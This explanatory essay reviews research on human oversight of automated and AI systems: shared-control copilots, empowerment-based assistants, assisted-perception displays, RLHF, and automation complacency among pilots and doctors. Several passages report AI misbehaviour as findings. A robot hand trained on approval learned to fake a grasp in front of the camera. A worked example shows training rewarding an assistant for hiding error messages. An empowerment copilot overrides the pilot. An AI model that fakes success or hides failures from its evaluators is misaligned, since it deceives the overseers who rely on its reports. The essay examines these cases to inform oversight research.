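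The drone study by Backman and colleagues was much larger than the one from 2018. Twenty-eight people made 560 landings with a physical drone, half of them with help. The room had nine numbered platforms, and an instructor told the pilot, but not the copilot, which one to use. Pilots stood 11 metres behind the centre platform, where depth is hard to judge, while the copilot had two cameras that looked down from the drone. A landing counted as a success if the drone came to rest on the designated platform, below set speeds. With the copilot's help, the success rate rose from 51.4 to 98.2 percent. The best unaided pilot succeeded in 80 percent of landings, and the worst assisted pilot in 90 percent.

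Backman and colleagues also tried the 2018 algorithm on their simulated landings. It failed to learn when the layout of the platforms changed from flight to flight, so its original results may depend on a fairly simple setting.

More recent studies have moved to manipulation. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a copilot for meshing gears, threading a nut and inserting a peg, tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance. The copilot raised success at threading the nut by up to 30 percent. A trial counted as a success if the peg reached the bottom of its hole, or if the nut turned by at least 180 degrees. The training reward again combined a general part with a signal for success.

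In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy that follows written instructions. They chose ten simulated tasks with changed instructions or rearranged objects. The robot alone succeeded in 15.0 percent of attempts. With occasional human corrections, it succeeded in 92.6 to 97.4 percent, depending on how the system combined the commands. The person gave input 11 to 30 percent of the time. People who controlled the robot alone succeeded slightly more often, in 98.8 percent of attempts, but took 46 seconds on average instead of 11 to 13.

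This result is more encouraging for oversight than the landing game, because the robot already had its instruction. The person helped by noticing that the arm was reaching for the wrong object. That required recognising the right object and seeing where the arm was going, but not knowing a goal hidden from the robot. Anyone can do this when the object is a mug on a table, and all these later studies likewise scored success by a physical state that a person or a sensor could observe.

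### Helping without inferring a goal

The strongest attempt to apply this work to language models is assistance by empowerment. The assistant tries to preserve or increase the person's ability to affect what happens, instead of working out what the person wants, on the theory that this ability will be useful for almost any goal.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state $s$ as

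$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions by the person and $S_T$ is the state $T$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the actions determine that state. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If a person can reliably bring about any one of $k$ different outcomes, their empowerment is $\log_2 k$, so two outcomes give one bit and four give two.

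Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. If the only possible outcomes are the destinations behind the doors, opening B and C gives the person one bit of empowerment. Also opening A and D adds nothing. A robot that tries to guess the destination might open B for someone who wants to go through C.

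Their simulations show why guessing a person's goal can be risky. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that an assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the goal from a list of two that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing from the list, the person reached it in 55 percent of trials. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and the two stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment instead of guessing the goal always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps.

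Du and colleagues then added empowerment to the reward of a Lunar Lander copilot. Calculating it exactly would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random futures from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with an ordinary one. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17 percent with the ordinary one. Participants reported that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task significantly easier. They also rated it higher for control, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

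The copilot was also rewarded for landing at the right site, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one, so an assistant rewarded only for keeping options open has an incentive to prevent the landing the pilot wants.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

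*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often propose a long block that begins well but then commits the programmer to a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

They use effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum over all possible behaviour. The information that a programmer's next word carries about the finished program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. If the next word is almost certain, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the result, so the assistant may as well type it.

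This leads to a simple procedure for choosing training examples. A program is cut off at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word). The procedure multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the running products are 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036. With a threshold of 1 in 16, the value used in the study with human programmers, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and stop.

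The training method does not require anyone to judge whether a suggestion is good. The training programs were another language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept the incorrect ones. The method is attractive for oversight because it has no evaluator whose mistakes could corrupt the training signal.

Eighteen people tried the empowerment assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The other assistant was untrained and limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of its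 suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). Relevance ratings for the two assistants did not differ significantly.

These figures show that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but they are weaker evidence that it left people better able to get what they wanted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment.

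Ellis and colleagues' evidence on correct programs comes from simulations in which another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one of the assistants they trained, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests. The human participants also had test cases, so they could run their code to find out whether it worked. Ellis and colleagues note that their results cover only competitive programming and that other code may differ a good deal in style and difficulty.

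The simulations also used a score that lowers the credit for a correct program as the programmer reads and writes more text. The penalty for writing a token is five times the penalty for reading a suggested one, on the grounds that code is often harder to produce than to check. That ratio is reasonable for a competent programmer with tests, but someone who can't follow the code could read every line without checking it. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that a suggestion can look good and introduce a bug. Their training rule selects for predictable text, and a common mistake may be as predictable as a correct line.

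### Influence without judgement

An assistant that leaves important decisions to a person is useful when that person can evaluate the options. Suppose an AI system offers the reactor official ten designs, only one of which is safe. The official's choice determines which reactor gets built, so their empowerment is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. But they can't tell which design is safe, so they have to pick at random, with a 90 percent chance of picking a dangerous one. If the system offered only the safe design, their empowerment would be zero and the country would have a safe reactor.

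Effective empowerment doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how much a person's choice affects the outcome, whether or not they had a reason for it. An official who chooses by rolling a ten-sided die also scores 3.3 bits, the highest possible value, because the roll completely determines the outcome.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the standard measure has no clear link to attaining goals and ignores people's limited rationality. They start instead from the probability that a person's actual behavior would attain a given goal, discounted for delay, and combine this figure across many possible goals. Without the discount, the official's score for the goal of a safe reactor is 0.1. If a trustworthy label identified the safe design and the official followed it, the score would rise to 1, while the standard measure would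 stay at 3.3 bits.

This is a better description of the kind of power the official needs. But to calculate this power, the AI system needs an accurate model of what the official will do and which reactors are safe. If it wrongly models a dangerous design as safe, it will calculate that the official is well placed to get a safe reactor, and the official has no way to find the error. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

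Giving one person more influence can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued other goals nearby. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated layouts. People who live near the reactor also have a stake in the official's choice, and an assistant that gives the official more options does not give any to those residents.

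There is still a good argument for preserving influence that a person can't yet use well, because they may learn something later or find an expert they trust. Suppose the official picks one of the ten designs blindly. Suppose also that every dangerous reactor will eventually have an accident if it keeps running, and that half of the dangerous reactors give a clear warning first. If the official can order a shutdown, the chance of an accident falls from 90 percent to 45 percent. The power to order a shutdown doesn't help with the reactors that give no warning, because the official never learns that there is a reason to use it.

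## Two displays that changed what people believed

The copilots in the landing game changed how the craft responded to a pilot's commands. An assistant can instead change what the pilot sees. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) tested this with a spacecraft display that exaggerated tilt, and people kept the craft more level. Three years earlier, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

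The false tilt display seems to have helped people understand what the craft was doing, while the accurate video of the hand misled the people who judged it.

### Choosing what the user sees

Reddy attributes some of pilots' trouble to biases in planning. In Lunar Lander, for example, the best explanation of people's play was that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A copilot can correct for that by changing the pilot's commands. *Assisted Perception* deals with faults in perception, such as misjudging a distance or reacting to a delayed image.

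The assistant uses its own sensors to estimate the state of the world. It then looks for a picture or message that will lead the user to the same estimate. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the assistant gives to state $s$, and let $\hat{b}_H(s \mid o)$ be its prediction of what the user will believe after seeing $o$. The assistant shows whichever $o$ minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_s b(s) \log_2 \frac{b(s)}{\hat{b}_H(s \mid o)}$$

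This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero only when the two are the same.

Suppose the assistant guides a blind person through a house and can mention one nearby object at a time. It assigns a 90 percent probability to the person being in the bathroom and 10 percent to the hallway. It predicts that the person will put the bathroom at 80 percent if it mentions the shower, but stay at 50 percent if it mentions a wall. The divergence between its estimate and the person's would be 0.05 bits for the shower and 0.53 bits for the wall, so it mentions the shower.

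The assistant can do this without knowing where the user wants to go, but it needs a model of how the user interprets what they see or hear, which it learns from practice attempts. After each attempt, the user tells the assistant what they were trying to do. The assistant works out what a competent user would have done in each possible state and searches for beliefs that would make the user's actual choices sensible. If a pilot does nothing while the craft leans by ten degrees, for example, the pilot may think it is upright.

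This step depends on knowing the right action. For the lander, Reddy and colleagues could write a one-line rule that if the craft leans one way, it should fire the thruster that turns it back. Nobody has such a rule for approving reactors. If the official rejects a design, they could have misread a drawing or have a low tolerance for risk, and an assistant that doesn't know the correct decision can't tell which.

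### Twelve people and four tasks

Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In one, they identified handwritten digits from rows of pixels that appeared one at a time. When the assistant chose the order of the rows, average accuracy was 74.2 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for a random order. The difference was small but statistically significant. Accuracy was much lower when the rows appeared from top to bottom.

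In another task, people navigated a small grid using text messages about nearby objects, some of which the researchers had deliberately left off the participants' maps. The assistant learned from people's moves that mentioning objects missing from the maps was useless, and people then reached their goals significantly faster than without help. A version that didn't learn this kept mentioning the missing objects, and people did not rate its guidance as any more helpful than ordinary messages.

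The third task was a driving game in which the picture repeatedly froze for a quarter of a second. Drivers could tell there was a delay, but they steered as if there were none. The assistant received the same frozen pictures, predicted the car's current position, and drew the scene from there instead. Scores rose substantially, and average agreement with the statement "I was able to keep the car on the road" rose from 1.67 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale.

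The driving result is the most relevant of the first three to oversight, because the assistant had no more information about the road than the drivers did. It was better at working out what that information implied. Drivers could benefit from its conclusions without being able to reproduce them, and they could tell if the conclusions were bad because the car would end up on the grass.

The fourth task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players used the left and right thrusters to keep the craft level on the way down. The researchers blended the body of the craft into the background and drew a separate line to indicate its tilt. The assistant could change only the angle of this line. It estimated how the angle each player seemed to perceive differed from the angle on the screen, then adjusted the line to compensate. For example, if a player reads a 15-degree line as 10 degrees and the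 craft is leaning by 10 degrees, the assistant draws the line at 15.

Each person flew ten times with an accurate line and then ten times with the adjusted one. The assistant learned that players underestimated tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt shown by the line, by different amounts for different people. The average tilt of the craft fell significantly. Players also found it easier to tell when the craft was tilting (an average rating of 6.33 out of 7, up from 5.67), although they did not feel significantly more able to straighten it in time. Everyone flew without help first, because the assistant had to learn from those flights, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But performance was fairly constant during the unassisted flights and improved sharply once assistance began, which suggests practice was not the main cause.

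It is less certain that the display made people's beliefs more accurate. A player who reacts more strongly to a steeper line would fly better even with no clearer idea of the craft's true angle. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure real users' beliefs, but they could measure those of a simulated blind user who navigated a house using messages about nearby objects. When the assistant chose the messages, the probability that the simulated user gave to its true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49, and it reached its goal in every trial instead of 73 percent of them. However, the assistant already had the exact rule by which this user formed beliefs, which it will never have for a person.

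### A hand trained on approval

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training AI agents to do things that people can recognise but find hard to specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip. The method became the basis for training language models on human feedback.

The agent starts by acting at random. The system selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to score behaviour so that its scores match these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

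$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the predicted chance that a person will choose the first clip is 73 percent. If people choose the second clip more often than predicted, training raises its score relative to the first. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour to earn higher predicted scores. People then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

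The method needs little human effort. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' true scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

Christiano and colleagues made human judgement the agent's only guide. They removed other clues, such as an episode ending when a robot falls over, and the usual penalties for large torques, because people can't see torque in a video. Dropping the parts of a goal that people can't see is a sensible way to test whether they can teach the rest. But it would be a poor way to approve a reactor, because the pipes need to last even though the official can't see how they will corrode.

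OpenAI describes the hand in its account of the method's limitations. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a grip. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the evaluators' single viewpoint. On a flat screen, a hand 15 centimetres to the right of centre and 1.5 metres away appears in the same spot as a ball 20 centimetres to the right and 2 metres away, so a viewer can't see the half metre between them. Moving a hand into line with a ball is also much easier than learning to pick the ball up.

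Neither of the training method's two protections against mistakes helped. One was that the reward predictor allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person had answered at random, but the evaluators consistently erred in favour of the same trick.

The other protection was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. This helps when the reward predictor misjudges behaviour that people judge correctly. In the video game Pong, agents trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A person who sees such a rally can correct the predictor. With the hand, more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the error.

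OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The episode is good evidence that this kind of failure can occur on a simple task, but OpenAI's account is a few sentences and an animation. It doesn't report how often people wrongly accepted a grasp or how often the hand grasped the object after the lines were added.

### Hiding failures and proving too much

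Lang and colleagues cite the hand as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw. Their theory describes two ways in which training on such judgements can go wrong. As before, $V$ is the true value of what a system did and $J$ is its value in the eyes of the evaluator. The evaluator can err in either direction:

$$E^+ = \max(0, J - V) \qquad E^- = \max(0, V - J)$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the result, and $E^-$ is the amount by which they underestimate it. The definitions compare the averages for a trained system with those for the best achievable system:

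- Deceptive inflation: the trained system causes more overestimation and has a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the trained system causes less underestimation but has a lower true value.

Scott Emmons, who helped develop the theory, gives household examples of both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also keep carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, to prove that the cleaning is under way. This is overjustification, because the parents learn something true, but the display disturbs their evening and slows the cleaning.

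The software assistant that hides error messages shows how deceptive inflation arises. Suppose it has installed one package and can try to install a second, with a 50% chance of success. The user values having both packages at 11, and having only the first at 1 if the assistant never tried the second. A logged failure is worth −4, and a hidden one −5 because the user dislikes concealment. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the user considers a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely, and so scores the result at −2, the average of −5 and 1.

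| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The apparent value of hiding failures is the average of 11 and −2. Training therefore rewards hiding them, although the user would be better off with the honest assistant. Honesty would score higher only if the user were more than 83 percent sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

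Too much suspicion leads to overjustification. With a different pair of packages, having only the first is worth 1 and having both is worth 6. The second again installs successfully half the time, and a visible failure reduces the total to 0. By default, the installer reports only errors. It can also produce a long report of a success, but the user would rather not read it, so having both packages is then worth only 5. When the log doesn't mention the second package, this suspicious user thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that it is installed, and so values the result at 1.5.

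| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and report only errors | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Try, and report everything | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't try | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training now favours the long reports. A more trusting user, who thought there was a 90 percent chance that silence meant success, would score a silent log at 5.5, and training would favour something worse: an assistant that never tries to install the second package. In this example, no level of trust makes training favour the best behaviour, because an assistant that doesn't try always leaves a silent log, while one that tries and reports only errors leaves a silent log half the time and an error the other half. Telling evaluators to be more or less sceptical is therefore not enough.

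In the interview, Filan suggests that overjustification may have a benefit the definition leaves out. Someone worried about what an AI system is doing might gladly give up some performance to be better informed. This seems right when the person can use the information, as the user can with an installation report. The reactor official, however, would gain little from another thousand pages of simulation results.

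Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons explains that the researchers deliberately ignored what goes on inside the system, so that a behaviour found by trial and error can count as deception. The hand fits this description. Training reinforced whatever positions people preferred on the screen, so the hand didn't need a concept of a camera or an evaluator.

Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for what the user could see. In the example with the long reports, it recovered the best behaviour whether the user was trusting or suspicious, but it did not reliably work for hidden errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the user's comparisons can't show how much worse it is to suppress them. The method also needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs, as did the tilt display, which had to learn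 its model from players' mistakes.

### What would have exposed each error

On this theory, a display should produce an accurate belief, whether or not the display itself is accurate. A rule requiring every display to show the world as it is would have banned the helpful tilt line and allowed the misleading video.

The two systems also differed in their objectives: the display assistant was meant to bring the player's belief into line with its own estimate of the tilt, while the hand was trained to gain approval. If the display assistant had been trained on players' ratings of how level the craft was, it could have earned perfect ratings by drawing the line upright on every flight. Lang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, and that the system can't write the display directly. An AI system that reports on its own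 work can directly write what its evaluator sees.

Even an assistant with the right objective can mislead the player. If its sensor shows the craft leaning left when it is leaning right, the assistant will try to convince the player that the craft is leaning left. Doing so can reduce the KL divergence to zero, because the formula compares the player's belief with the assistant's belief, not with the truth.

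In the lander game, such an error would become apparent within about ten seconds, because the player would fire the wrong thruster, tip the craft further and crash. The researchers also recorded the craft's true angle throughout each flight and judged the assistant by that record. The player couldn't easily check the line against the faint body of the craft, but neither the landing nor the recorded angle depended on what the player believed.

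When the hand failed to grasp the object, by contrast, the evaluators saw no consequence, and training rewarded only their approval. Independent scoring would have been easy, because the simulator tracked the positions of the hand and the object, and a few lines of code could have checked whether the object moved when the hand did. The hand's training met most of the other conditions for a good shared-control experiment, since people knew what they wanted and trials were easy to repeat. But without a visible outcome or an independent score, more trials only gave the agent more practice at making failed grasps look successful.

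### Did oversight fail, or only the camera?

Much of the concern about deceptive AI centers on deceptive alignment, in which a system convinces people that it shares their aims while planning to act against them later. The online essay *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* considers other ways oversight can fail. In the discussion that followed, alignment researchers disagreed about how to classify the hand.

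One view was that the hand should be called a "camouflage failure" rather than a failure of scalable oversight, because the problem didn't arise from trying to supervise something superhuman. One participant replied that Anthropic uses "scalable oversight" broadly enough to cover people who lack the information to give good feedback. Another argued that most failures of scalable oversight follow the same pattern as the hand, in which people try to select for good results and get results that look good to the overseer. The hand would then belong in both categories.

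The broad usage identifies the cause correctly, because training on approval rewards whatever the evaluator mistakes for success, whether the mistake comes from a bad camera angle or from ignorance of reactor physics. The narrow usage is more helpful for choosing a remedy. Anyone who can judge depth can recognise a grasp, so the evaluators watching the hand had an information gap. White lines closed it, and a second camera to one side should have done so too. That success doesn't show that more information would help an evaluator with a competence gap.

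Finding the missing information can also take competence. Suppose the researchers had added a second camera, and the hand had then learned to press the ball against the table instead of picking it up. Both cameras might show what looked like a grasp. A person who understood grasping would think to check whether the hand could lift the ball. The official wouldn't know what to check in a reactor design, and might not suspect that anything was missing.

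The official seems to lack more than information, because no camera can show an accident that hasn't happened yet. Somebody has to infer it from the design, and the official can't check the inference. One could argue otherwise, since the full history of events in Lang and colleagues' theory includes everything that eventually happens, and the official would certainly recognise an accident.

If an official tended to dismiss small risks, an assistant like the one in the lander game could exaggerate a risk gauge just enough to offset this, as the lander assistant did with the tilt line. The official's beliefs about the reactor would then match the assistant's estimates, and the official would approve the designs it rated as safe. If the assistant was wrong about one of them, the official would be wrong too, and it could take decades for anyone to find out.

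## Pilots and doctors supervising automated systems

The people who judged the robot hand watched the clips and mistakenly believed it had grasped the object. Pilots and plant operators, by contrast, often have accurate instruments and know how to read them, but stop checking because the automation works so well. This is the best argument that research on operators applies to oversight of AI, because people can stop checking whether or not anyone will ever learn the result.

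### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and flight decks whose designers had automated as much as they could. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at such monitoring, and that automation erodes the skill they need to take over.

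Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

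Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. A former expert who has spent a long time watching may therefore perform like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran processes by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this.

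Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills. At one plant, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present.

### One hundred events in a flight simulator

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today (2000) described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

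Eighty students, none of them recruited as pilots, each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

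The aid failed to announce six of the events, and on six other occasions it gave students instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

| Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
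|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so the last six events count as correct for them.)

The aid improved the overall score, so total accuracy alone would have supported using it. But it added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.52 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would stop being worthwhile if it was wrong on about one event in five. If each error caused by the aid did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, it would stop being worthwhile at about one in forty. The same calculation for the reactor official would require knowing how often the AI system is wrong and how often the official goes along with it.

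On average, students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent, so simple overconfidence in it doesn't explain the results. Students who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer, although this could be because students who caught its mistakes counted more of them.

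Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They had the competence and information to avoid the error, so a gap in either doesn't explain it.

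In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed. That makes sense, because an instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

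### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video while they look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) examines how well doctors who regularly use such software detect adenomas without it.

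Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial, using it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

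On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, no higher than the doctors had achieved before they had the software. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI after the introduction would miss this and conclude that the software helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials may reflect worse performance in the group without AI.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for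 patients' age and sex, but not for workload. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but there were too few to rule out a decline.

Other studies have not found a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while they had the software, but afterwards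 their rate did not differ significantly from the one at the start. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection over three years in colonoscopies without AI, although doctors may also have improved with experience in that time.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would suggest a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that medical AI does lasting damage to doctors' skills is therefore weak so far, while the simulator experiments provide much firmer evidence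 that people check less when they have an aid.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Even in the colonoscopy studies, doctors could see only the adenomas they found. When they missed one, the colon looked healthy, and cancer might appear years later or never. If the Polish doctors did become less attentive, they could not have known it from what they saw during the examination.

There is no obvious reason for such lapses to become rarer when outcomes are harder to see. People lose concentration because failures are rare, and a better AI system makes failures rarer still. People trust an aid more when it seems to do well, and a flaw that stays hidden for decades does not reduce that trust. Skill should suffer even more because, as Bainbridge notes, people develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback. An official who has never learned whether a reactor they approved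 was safe has had no chance to develop that skill.

The students had to watch gauges and steer at the same time, while the official makes a single important decision and may have months to consider it. The findings about sustained attention are therefore probably less relevant to the official. But shutting down an engine is also an important decision, and the pilots still acted on a single message. None of these experiments gave anyone months to decide, so they don't show how much the extra time would help.

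The findings apply more directly to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and often ask for permission along the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Fact-checkers who use AI, and researchers who lose track of experiments that agents run for them, may be similarly vulnerable. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals can feed back into training.

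### Remedies that need an answer key

In each of these studies, the researchers had a way to detect lapses. Skitka's team chose the twelve events on which the aid would fail. The colonoscopy researchers couldn't tell which patients had a missed adenoma, but laboratory tests can confirm the adenomas doctors find, and similar groups of patients should have roughly similar numbers of them. A fall in the detection rate is therefore a warning sign that doctors are missing more. Researchers couldn't calculate such a rate from a handful of reactor designs that all differ and whose correct verdicts are unknown.

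The usual remedies require the same knowledge. Training people on an aid's failures requires examples of those failures, and feedback requires someone who can tell the trainee whether a decision was right. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. This works when people can do the job, but the official has never been able to design a reactor, and practising wouldn't reveal which attempts were safe. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers can prepare people for the rare events they know about but can teach only general strategies for anything else.

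A newer method gives the person a short list of answers instead of one recommendation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes systems that produce lists guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise a person chooses. This improves accuracy on some tasks. But setting the length of the list requires past cases with known answers, and the person still has to recognise the right answer.

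Even the simplest advice, to check the aid against the instruments, depends on the instruments being reliable and independent of the aid. The students' gauges were always right. The official's simulation results came from the same AI system that designed the reactor, so a mistaken assumption could make the design and the results wrong in the same way.

Greater suspicion helps little without an independent check. Suppose 95 of 100 reactor designs are sound, and an official who can't tell the good from the bad becomes warier and rejects one in five. On average, the official will reject 19 sound designs and one flawed one. The share of flawed designs accepted falls only from 100 percent to 80 percent, and the country loses a fifth of its sound reactors.

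Planting known flaws in the files would still help somewhat. If engineers insert a pipe that is obviously too thin and the official approves the design, they have found a lapse in attention without needing to know whether the rest of the design is safe. Engineers could learn from such tests whether the official reads the file at all, but they would learn much less about whether the official can catch flaws that no engineer knows how to plant.

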